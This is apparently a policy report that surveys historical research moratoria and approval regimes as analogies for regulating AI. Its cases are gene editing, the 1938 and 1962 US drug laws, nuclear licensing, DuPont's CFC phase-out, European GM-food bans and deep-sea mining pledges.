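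In May 2025 two scientific societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, joined an industry body, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, in urging a ten-year international moratorium. The alliance represents companies that develop cell and gene therapies, so this is a clear example of businesses asking for a long delay. However, the delay would cost most of them almost nothing, because they treat existing patients and do not edit embryos. They would also suffer if someone else's scandal turned the public against all gene editing. Their self-interest is therefore consistent with the safety argument, as it was for the airlines of the 1920s.

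Within months, new American start-ups nonetheless announced plans for research on embryo editing. One, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's Sam Altman, and said it would not try to create a child unless research showed that the technique was safe. Another, Manhattan Genomics, said it aimed to prevent inherited disease. Neither plan necessarily breaks the proposed moratorium, which concerns births rather than laboratory work. Congress has kept renewing its clause but has not enacted a ten-year ban.

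Federal officials see little of what such companies do before they apply for a trial. Since the 1990s, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, so private money funds it. Cook-Deegan noticed the same effect in fertility research, where the government refused to fund the work and so lost the chance to supervise it.

### What held each pause together

| Pause | What stopped | Who could enforce it | Planned end | What happened |
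|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment | Nobody | A conference in early 1975 | Ended on time, with graded rules |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Higher-risk work in one city | The city council | Three months | Doubled in length, then became an ordinance |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | One kind of work on one virus | Nobody directly, but governments funded most of it | 60 days | Lasted a year |
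| Virus funding, 2014–17 | Certain work on three viruses | The US government, for work it funded | A new federal policy | Ended with case-by-case review |
| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Births from edited embryos | National authorities, unevenly | None at first; later proposals of five and ten years | Broken by 2018; bans remain in many countries |

A narrow definition helped in every case, because researchers who stopped one kind of experiment could carry on with the rest of their work. It was not enough for heritable editing, which lacked a small group of laboratories and a funder they all needed.

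The length of a pause mattered less than having rules ready to replace it. The influenza researchers' 60-day pause lasted six times as long as planned, but the agreement held because they were waiting for governments to write safety conditions. The recombinant DNA pause could end on time because the scientists at Asilomar had rules to adopt, even if they were rough.

Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the recombinant DNA guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful. He writes that scientists competing to clone the first mammalian genes would accept temporary limits on the race but not a permanent limit on their speed.

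## Approval before use: medicines and nuclear power

Since 1938, American drug companies have not been allowed to sell a new medicine until the FDA has had a chance to review it. The MONITOR Act would place a similar requirement on AI developers. Companies also need federal permission to build a nuclear reactor. Yet the FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, while American utilities have started up only three new power reactors in the past 30 years.

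### The elixir and the law of 1938

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without testing whether it was safe. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

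The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the recall, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize the drug only because it was sold as an "elixir", which meant a solution containing alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have charged the company with breaking the law.

A bill to replace the weak 1906 food and drug law had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, describes the opposition to it in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Drug makers said it would take away Americans' right to treat themselves, and companies in several industries warned that the agriculture secretary, who then oversaw the FDA, would become a "czar". Newspapers and magazines, which feared losing advertising, barely reported on the bill. But most opponents expected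 some law to pass and worried about losing their customers' trust, so they concentrated on weakening the bill.

Manufacturers had considerable success. In 1936 the House rejected, by 190 votes to 70, a compromise that would have let the FDA police advertising that affected health. That job stayed with the Federal Trade Commission, which could do little more than order an advertiser to stop. They also won limits on the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in many places at once.

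The main bill did not require a safety review before sale. Its drafters thought a general licensing system was politically impossible. Cavers concedes that the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed the bill earlier. After the deaths, the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, proposed banning the sale of a new drug until the government found that it was "not unsafe". Congress chose a more lenient House version, under which a company had to submit its safety tests but could start selling after 60 days unless the secretary objected or extended the review to as long as 180 days.

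The industry accepted this. In *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*, Hoge, writing as a lawyer for medicine manufacturers, did not object to the clause's "purpose and principle". But he worried that a mistaken refusal could keep a useful drug off the market indefinitely and discourage companies from developing others. Existing products did not face that risk, because older drugs could stay on sale unless the FDA proved them dangerous (Lehnhard, 1973, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*).

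### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The 1938 law did not require companies to prove that a drug worked, and it allowed a drug to be sold if the FDA missed its 60-day deadline. In September 1960 an Ohio company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Germany. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. According to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, she returned the application as incomplete before the deadline and kept asking for better data, despite heavy pressure from the company.

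In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide. The United States had about 17, roughly ten of them from the company's trials, in which more than 1,000 American doctors had received thalidomide as an experimental product and given it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients. As critics of the new law point out, the old law had kept the drug out of American pharmacies, but it had done little to control the trials.

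Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959. His 1961 bill would have required proof that drugs worked, but it also threatened the industry's profits. MDedge reports that Kefauver wanted to let competitors make a patented drug after three years in return for royalties, and to refuse patents on modified drugs that were not significantly better than the originals.

Industry witnesses told a House committee in June 1962 that the effectiveness rule would harm patients. Eugene Beesley, chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, said that "disease and death can result from unnecessary delay", according to the Cry Wolf Project. His colleague Theodore Klumpp said that a finding by qualified clinicians that a drug worked should be enough, and that the FDA should not have to settle disagreements between experts.

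President Kennedy had endorsed the bill in April, but FDA officials did not expect the effectiveness rule to pass. In *Winton Rankin* (1974), a National Library of Medicine oral history, a former deputy commissioner recalls that some of the agency's doctors opposed the rule because they doubted that a government agency could judge whether drugs worked.

In July, Kefauver and his staff gave Kelsey's story to the Washington Post. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it eight days later. Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had missed its deadline. Companies also had to report side effects, get patients' consent to trials and accept wider inspections. But they kept their patents, and Congress dropped most of Kefauver's measures on prices.

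| Provision | In a bill before the disaster? | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for cosmetics | Yes, from 1933 | Enacted them in 1938 |
| FDA control of drug advertising | Yes, from 1933 | Refused in 1938, then agreed for prescription drugs in 1962 |
| Safety review before sale | No | Enacted it in 1938 |
| Proof that a drug works | Yes, from 1961 | Enacted it in 1962 |
| Tighter control of drug trials | Partly | Enacted it in 1962, with additions drafted by the FDA |
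| Competitors' right to make patented drugs | Yes, from 1961 | Dropped it |

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now routinely say new regulatory laws follow tragedies. The elixir deaths led to a new clause aimed at their cause, while thalidomide helped pass a clause about whether drugs work, even though the drug's problem was its safety. Neither disaster was enough to pass everything the sponsors wanted.

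*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That description doesn't fit the 1962 effectiveness rule, which Kefauver had proposed more than a year before most Americans heard of thalidomide. Rankin thought that, without Kefauver's hearings, Congress would have passed a weaker law in the late 1960s.

### What the 1962 law cost patients

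In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's costs. Using data from before 1962, mainly on the size of the drug market, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the law. They actually introduced an average of 16 a year after 1962. He then used demand for those drugs to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients.

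Peltzman estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year because some drugs were missing from the market, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. They saved at most $100 million to $150 million by not buying ineffective drugs. He put the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year, or about 6 percent of spending on drugs.

Critics doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. Companies had begun introducing fewer drugs before 1962, and the number also fell in other countries, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulators did not yet require proof of effectiveness. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold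 in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the American rules roughly halved it, a large effect but much less than the whole decline.

Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits. He judged whether drugs worked largely by whether doctors kept buying them, but doctors can easily credit a useless drug when patients recover without its help. The 1962 law led the FDA to re-examine the drugs it had cleared since 1938, and FDA reviewers eventually found about a third of them ineffective.

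Later researchers studied particular drugs that reached Americans late. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and caused dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Americans had also gone without safer heart drugs of the same type, so the delay probably did cause deaths, though practolol's side effects also show why regulators hesitate to approve new drugs.

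The FDA also made the opposite mistake when it approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Officials have more reason to fear a mistake like approving Vioxx than a long delay, because people who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. AIDS patients, however, knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and in 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access.

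### Paying for faster reviews

By then the FDA had too few reviewers for its workload. Drug companies had long resisted paying for reviews because they expected Congress to take the fees and cut the agency's budget by the same amount. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 addressed that objection by requiring that the fees be added to the FDA's existing budget. In return, the FDA promised that by 1997 it would complete 90 percent of standard reviews within 12 months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six. The law was set to expire after five years, so companies could withdraw their support if the service didn't improve. Congress has renewed it each time it was due to expire.

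The FDA used the fees to hire about 600 people. Congress's General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For a drug with annual sales of $100 million, approval 13 months sooner brings about $108 million in earlier sales. The fee for a full application was originally $100,000, which was a very good deal for companies, and they still pay it willingly now that it is more than $4 million.

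Researchers disagree about whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. The General Accounting Office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.1 percent to 3.5 percent. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers had rushed. The FDA disputed their data. The same year, Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. By these estimates, faster reviews would have saved more years than were lost even if that upper limit were doubled.

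Some people worry more about the quality of the evidence. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although the agency's outside advisers had voted against it. Herder (2023) argues in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that the FDA needs structural reform to restore its scientific rigour. He draws on interviews with senior FDA officials and on other drugs approved the same way.

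### Reactor licences and the liability cap

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, so in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

Manufacturers and utilities also wanted protection from lawsuits before they would build. Insurers offered only $60 million of cover per reactor, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8 percent of that estimate.

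The cap was supposed to be a ten-year measure for a new industry. Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs to 2065. Reactor owners now fund the coverage themselves, and it has grown to about $16 billion. Nuclear companies thus accepted strict licensing as part of an arrangement that limited what they could lose in court.

California added its own condition in 1976, banning new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of the most radioactive waste. Legislators acted days before a referendum on much stricter limits, which voters then rejected by about two to one. The milder law still stopped plants, including the planned Sundesert reactors, which a San Diego utility gave up on in 1978 after failing to get an exemption. Other utilities challenged the law, but the Supreme Court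 upheld it in 1983 on the grounds that states may decide whether a power plant makes economic sense.

The law was not formally a permanent ban, but the United States still has no permanent site for this waste. A utility cannot meet the condition by designing a safer reactor, because only the federal government can approve a national disposal site.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and researchers have not found clear evidence that it harmed anyone's health. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no operating licences for almost a year, and then required changes to plants that companies had partly built.

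American reactor orders collapsed years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which many people consider the end of the nuclear boom. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Slower growth in demand explains much of this. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, a rate that nearly doubles it in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth slowed to about 3 percent, which adds only a third in the same time. Utilities no longer needed the reactors they had ordered to meet the higher forecast, and they cancelled many coal plants too.

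The effects of interest rates and regulation are harder to separate because each made the other more expensive. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion in materials and labour, and the utility borrows that amount in equal yearly instalments. The table shows what the utility owes when the plant opens.

| | Built in 6 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| **5 percent interest** | $1.13 billion | $1.33 billion |
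| **12 percent interest** | $1.35 billion | $2.01 billion |

Six extra years of construction add about $190 million in costs at 5 percent interest and $660 million at 12 percent. A safety rule that caused this delay therefore cost more than three times as much in the early 1980s, when rates were high, as it would have in the 1960s.

Some of the increase in construction costs clearly came from regulation. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist, found that the inflation-adjusted cost of building nuclear plants rose by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68 percent for coal plants, which also had to add pollution controls in those years. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering and worker supervision, caused more than half of the rise in nuclear costs from 1976 to 1987. Safety rules add to those costs, but so do poor management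 and design changes during construction.

The licensing system could also hurt companies badly by withholding permission until after a plant was built. A utility finished the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island in the 1980s, but local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The NRC licensed the plant over their objections in 1989. By then the utility, which had spent more than $5 billion, had agreed to hand the plant over to the state for a dollar so that it could be closed.

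Reforms in 1989 and 1992 let companies get a single licence to build and run a reactor before they spent most of the money. The NRC then approved 14 reactors under the new system, but utilities have completed only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two opened seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two licensed reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity use had removed most of the reason to build the others. Licensing had been slow and expensive, but a licence was clearly not enough to get a reactor built.

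### Faster licensing since 2024

Legislators have tried again to speed up the process. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and became law in July 2024, directs the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. If a company wants to build an already approved design next to an existing reactor, the NRC must finish its technical review within 18 months and decide within 25.

The act also more than halved the hourly rate that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors. Because the NRC charges by the hour, a slower review costs the applicant more, whereas a drug company pays the FDA the same fee however long the review takes.

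In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. A month later he fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a specific reason. Supporters of nuclear power want faster decisions, but some worry that the public will not trust a regulator that answers to the White House.

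The reviews have become faster. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of a new type of reactor in Wyoming, about two years after TerraPower applied. The company still needs a licence to run the reactor. Electricity use is growing again, partly because of data centres, so a rise in reactor orders would not by itself prove that the licensing reforms had worked.

### When companies can get through

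The two systems differ in four ways that affect whether an approval rule slows products down or keeps them off the market.

| | New medicines | New reactors |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Trials that the company can run itself | A detailed safety review, plus conditions such as California's that a company cannot meet |
| **Deadline** | Usually 6 or 10 months for a full review, under the current fee agreement | No general deadline until the recent reforms |
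| **Capacity** | Fixed fees pay for extra reviewers | Hourly fees rise when reviews take longer |
| **Liability** | Patients can usually still sue | Capped since 1957 |

A clear approval standard helps companies even when it is demanding. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, but investors still fund trials because they know roughly what evidence the FDA will accept.

Deadlines work only if the regulator has enough staff. Suppose an agency can review 40 applications a year and receives 60. If applications are approved automatically when the deadline passes, as under the 1938 law, 20 products a year go on sale without a proper review. If every product needs the agency's approval, as under the 1962 law, the backlog after three years is 60 applications, which would take a year and a half to review. The proposed waiting period for AI models resembles the 1938 rule, because a company could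 go ahead when the period ended unless an agency extended it. The MONITOR Act resembles the 1962 rule.

Safety depends less on the regulator when companies are liable for harm. A drug company that can still be sued after approval has a reason to look for dangers that reviewers missed. A cap on liability weakens that incentive but does not remove it. The reactor that melted down at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only three months, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion.

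## When businesses came to back a restriction: CFCs, GM food and deep-sea mining

Drug companies and reactor owners accepted approval rules that Congress had imposed. In three other industries, companies came to support a limit or set one themselves: DuPont on its refrigerant gases, European supermarkets on genetically modified food, and carmakers on metals from the ocean floor. DuPont made the product it helped to restrict, while the supermarkets only bought the food they restricted and the carmakers had not yet bought any metal from the seabed.

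### DuPont's decade of resistance

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam insulation, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

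DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 it promised to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat, but asked legislators to wait two or three years for the research (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont later said that waiting had seemed safe because any ozone loss would be gradual and world production was not growing.

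DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs before DuPont did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the federal government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols.

Most European governments did not follow the American ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation for more than a decade.

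In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to oppose them. The pressure for regulation then eased, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

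### Before and after the treaty

The order of events matters, because people often credit the treaty to evidence that came after it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | DuPont backs an international limit on CFC production |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires them to halve CFC production by about 2000 |
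| October 1987 | Scientists report aircraft measurements that tie the hole to chlorine |
| 15 March 1988 | A scientific panel reports ozone losses over the northern hemisphere |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC production by 2000 |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had shown what caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that even during the talks few observers thought strong international controls were possible. The US Senate later approved the treaty unanimously, as Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee.

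DuPont also changed its position before the treaty, but by less than people often suppose. In 1986 it wanted to hold production at existing levels and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten. DuPont eventually supported the 50 percent cut, though it still said publicly that the science did not justify an immediate reduction.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

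DuPont said it had followed the science, and that explanation fits the events of 1988 well. The March panel, which included a DuPont scientist, found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. DuPont announced its phase-out nine days later. Earlier that month, its chairman, Richard Heckert, had told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

Scientific findings explain the 1986 change less well. DuPont's scientists concluded that summer that rising CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. But they used models similar to those in a report from the previous year, and researchers were still arguing about whether the ozone hole had a natural cause.

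Fear of American regulation better explains why businesses backed a restriction in 1986. In 1980 the EPA formally found that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to act. When it didn't, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production by 1986. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* describes how this put pressure on the administration, because American companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to give up CFCs.

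DuPont had already been in that position after the aerosol ban. The environmental manager of its CFC division believed that strict domestic rules would come unless the industry acted. A treaty would be milder than the rules he expected and would also bind DuPont's European competitors ICI and Atochem. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. Amodei now offers the same kind of conditional support.

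DuPont could afford a limit on CFCs because it had substitutes to sell. It had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Nobody would pay that while CFCs were freely available, but a limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. If DuPont sold two-fifths as much gas at five times the price, its revenue would double, although the substitutes also cost more to make.

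Customers could bear the higher price because they used so little of the gas. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4 percent.

There is less support for two other explanations, that DuPont's patents were running out and that it feared lawsuits over skin cancer. The CFC patents had already expired in the 1940s, according to Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998). DuPont's lawyers may well have worried about selling a product that its own scientists considered harmful, especially after the 1975 promise. But a patient would have struggled to prove that DuPont's gas had caused their tumour, and Maxwell and Briscoe do not list liability among the company's reasons.

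Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that people often cite the Montreal Protocol as one of the clearest examples of businesses influencing environmental negotiations. But governments influenced business at least as much. Without the threat of American rules, DuPont would have had little reason to restart its research on CFC substitutes or to want a treaty.

### What DuPont gave up

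CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the most common types earned poor profits. DuPont also expected to lead the market for replacements, which small producers would find hard to enter. Phasing out CFCs was still a sacrifice, because DuPont was closing a working business before it knew how well the replacement would sell.

DuPont's replacement for CFCs did not sell as well as the company had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, who had bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes that also damaged the ozone layer slightly. By 1991 DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and President George H.W. Bush moved up the American deadline from 2000 to the end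 of 1995.

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, credits much of this acceleration to the treaty's expert panels. Engineers from companies that used CFCs served on the panels and found that the companies could replace the chemicals faster than expected. Negotiators in 1987 could therefore set a modest limit and tighten it later, before they knew how every industry would manage without CFCs. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

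### How supermarkets turned against GM food

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, often to help the plants survive a weedkiller or resist insects. European regulators had approved several by the late 1990s. British shops sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée for about 18 percent less by weight than the ordinary kind, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

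Attitudes changed after American exporters began shipping GM and ordinary soya mixed together, so shoppers could no longer choose between them. The British public had also recently learned that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" could kill people, after officials had said for years that it was safe. In 1998, the frozen-food chain Iceland became the first in Britain to ban GM ingredients from its own products.

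In March 1999 Marks & Spencer did the same. It said there was a place for genetic modification but that customers were "concerned about the speed at which these developments are being pushed through" (The Irish Times' *Marks & Spencer says No to GM food*). Sainsbury's followed within days and formed a buying group with Marks & Spencer, Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and others to find non-GM supplies (Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food*, 1999).

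Tesco, the largest British chain, held out until April, when it agreed to remove GM ingredients where it could and label the rest. It did so even though the chair of the government's advisory committee on new foods had told MPs that the public needed GM food and that a moratorium would achieve nothing, according to The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods*. The food manufacturer Unilever announced a ban at about the same time as Tesco's decision.

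Most shoppers had not demanded this. In Tesco's survey, one in four wanted GM products off the shelves, according to Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM*. Marks & Spencer told members of the House of Lords that a rather small percentage of its customers had called for a ban. Even fewer shoppers wanted GM food, so a chain could please the minority that objected without annoying many others. Tesco's technical director said GM products offered customers no new benefits.

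### Why buyers had more power than producers

Monsanto and other seed companies sold to farmers, who sold to grain traders, who sold to food manufacturers. At the end of the chain, a few supermarkets sold most of Britain's groceries. A manufacturer that supplied all of them found it simpler to drop GM soya than to make two versions of every product. Schurman argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the industry's structure was a primary reason the campaign against GM food succeeded. Sentience Institute likewise concludes that campaigners can affect a technology more easily when buyers pressure sellers more than sellers pressure buyers.

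Seed companies could use safety data to persuade a regulator, but Tesco could still refuse to stock their products. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* reports that by late 1999 financial analysts were describing GM crops as a liability, Monsanto's shares had fallen sharply and its chief executive had apologised to Greenpeace for his "enthusiasm". Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* reports that some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions.

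The retailers gave up much less. Just over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products, less than 1 percent, contained GM soya or maize, according to The Independent. Sainsbury's had more work to do, reviewing more than 12,000 products with over 1,000 suppliers, and by July 1999 it said it had removed every GM ingredient (Farmers Weekly, *Sainsburys eliminates GM food*, 1999). But non-GM soya cost only slightly more, and a customer who could not buy GM biscuits would buy other biscuits from the same shop.

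The retailers' support weakened when the substitute became expensive. Besides banning GM ingredients, several chains had promised to sell poultry raised on non-GM feed. In 2013 Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op dropped that promise because they could no longer get enough non-GM soya.

### The halt in European approvals

European governments had stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, several months before most of the supermarkets acted. No law required this, but national governments had to vote on each application, and enough of them withheld support to block approval. In June 1999, after the supermarkets' announcements, five governments said openly that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain.

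Legislators could therefore meet the condition for ending the halt, and they did so in 2003 by passing the rules. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a type of sweetcorn. The retailers kept their own bans, so GM food did not return to British shelves in any quantity.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications, and that six countries had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it did not object to requiring approval before sale. The ruling came more than two years after approvals resumed, so it did little to end the halt.

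Governments still disagreed about growing GM crops. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation on its own territory for reasons other than safety, such as land use or public policy. Nineteen of the 28 members used this power for all or part of their territory. The change ended some of the deadlock, because a government no longer had to block a crop across the EU to keep it out of its own fields.

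### What critics say the halt cost

The American government said its maize growers lost about $300 million a year in exports to Europe. Developers also faced high costs after the halt ended. Getting a plant through EU approval can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026).

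Researchers have also estimated the lost benefits. In 2022 Emma Kovak and two colleagues calculated that if European farmers grew GM crops as widely as farmers elsewhere, the higher yields would prevent greenhouse gas emissions equal to 7.5 percent of those from EU agriculture. Most of the reduction would come from clearing less land in other countries, an effect that is hard to predict.

The most serious charge against Europe's halt concerns golden rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because the rice was delayed. Europe's halt can explain only part of that loss, because Indian regulators made their own decisions and the early varieties needed more work. But critics argue that European hostility made governments in poorer countries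 more cautious, partly because they feared losing exports.

Despite these drawbacks, defenders of the halt can point to better labelling and a choice for shoppers, though not to many illnesses that it prevented. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than ordinary ones.

### Europe's new rules for gene editing

Newer methods can change a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that the GM law covered plants made this way, and the Commission proposed a separate system for them in 2023. The new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Plants with changes that conventional breeding could produce will need only a check that they fit this category. Those with more complex changes will still need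 a risk assessment, authorisation and a label, and governments may ban farmers from growing them (ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*).

This time the food industry was divided. The German supermarket group REWE and other retailers joined about 350 companies in asking for labels on the final product, according to Demeter's *European food retailers call for labelling, traceability and patent protection of NGTs*. But 27 farming and food groups rejected compulsory labels as costly and hard to enforce (ISAAA's *27 EU Agri-food Value Chain Partners Sign Joint Position Paper* (2025)). For the simpler edited plants, legislators required labels on seed but not on food. A supermarket can still refuse such food, but it will have to trace the ingredients itself.

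### Carmakers and the ocean floor

Potato-sized nodules of rock on the deep seabed contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Carmakers need some of these metals for batteries, and mining companies hoped to sell to them, according to Business Recorder's *Google, BMW, Volvo, and Samsung SDI sign up to WWF call*. No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

In March 2021 BMW, the truck maker Volvo Group, Google and the battery maker Samsung SDI backed a moratorium on deep-sea mining proposed by the conservation group WWF. They promised not to buy deep-sea minerals, allow them into their supply chains or finance deep-sea mining (WWF's *Brands Back Call to Stop Seabed Mining* (2021)). WWF wants the moratorium to last until people comprehensively understand the risks, have exhausted the alternatives and can clearly show that mining will not reduce biodiversity. A mining company could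 not meet all three conditions by improving its own equipment, much as a utility cannot meet California's condition on nuclear waste.

Volkswagen, Scania, Patagonia and Triodos Bank joined later, according to Fish Focus' *Business Backlash Against Deep-Sea Mining Grows*. About 70 businesses and financial institutions, including Apple, now support a pause (NRDC's *The Trump Administration Is Racing to Launch the Deep-Sea Mining Industry*). In March 2026, 41 financial institutions told governments they were concerned about talks that could lead to mining. They have more than €3.9 trillion in assets, according to the Finance for Biodiversity Foundation's *Global Financial Institutions Statement to Governments on Deep-Seabed Mining* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how much they would otherwise have invested in mining.

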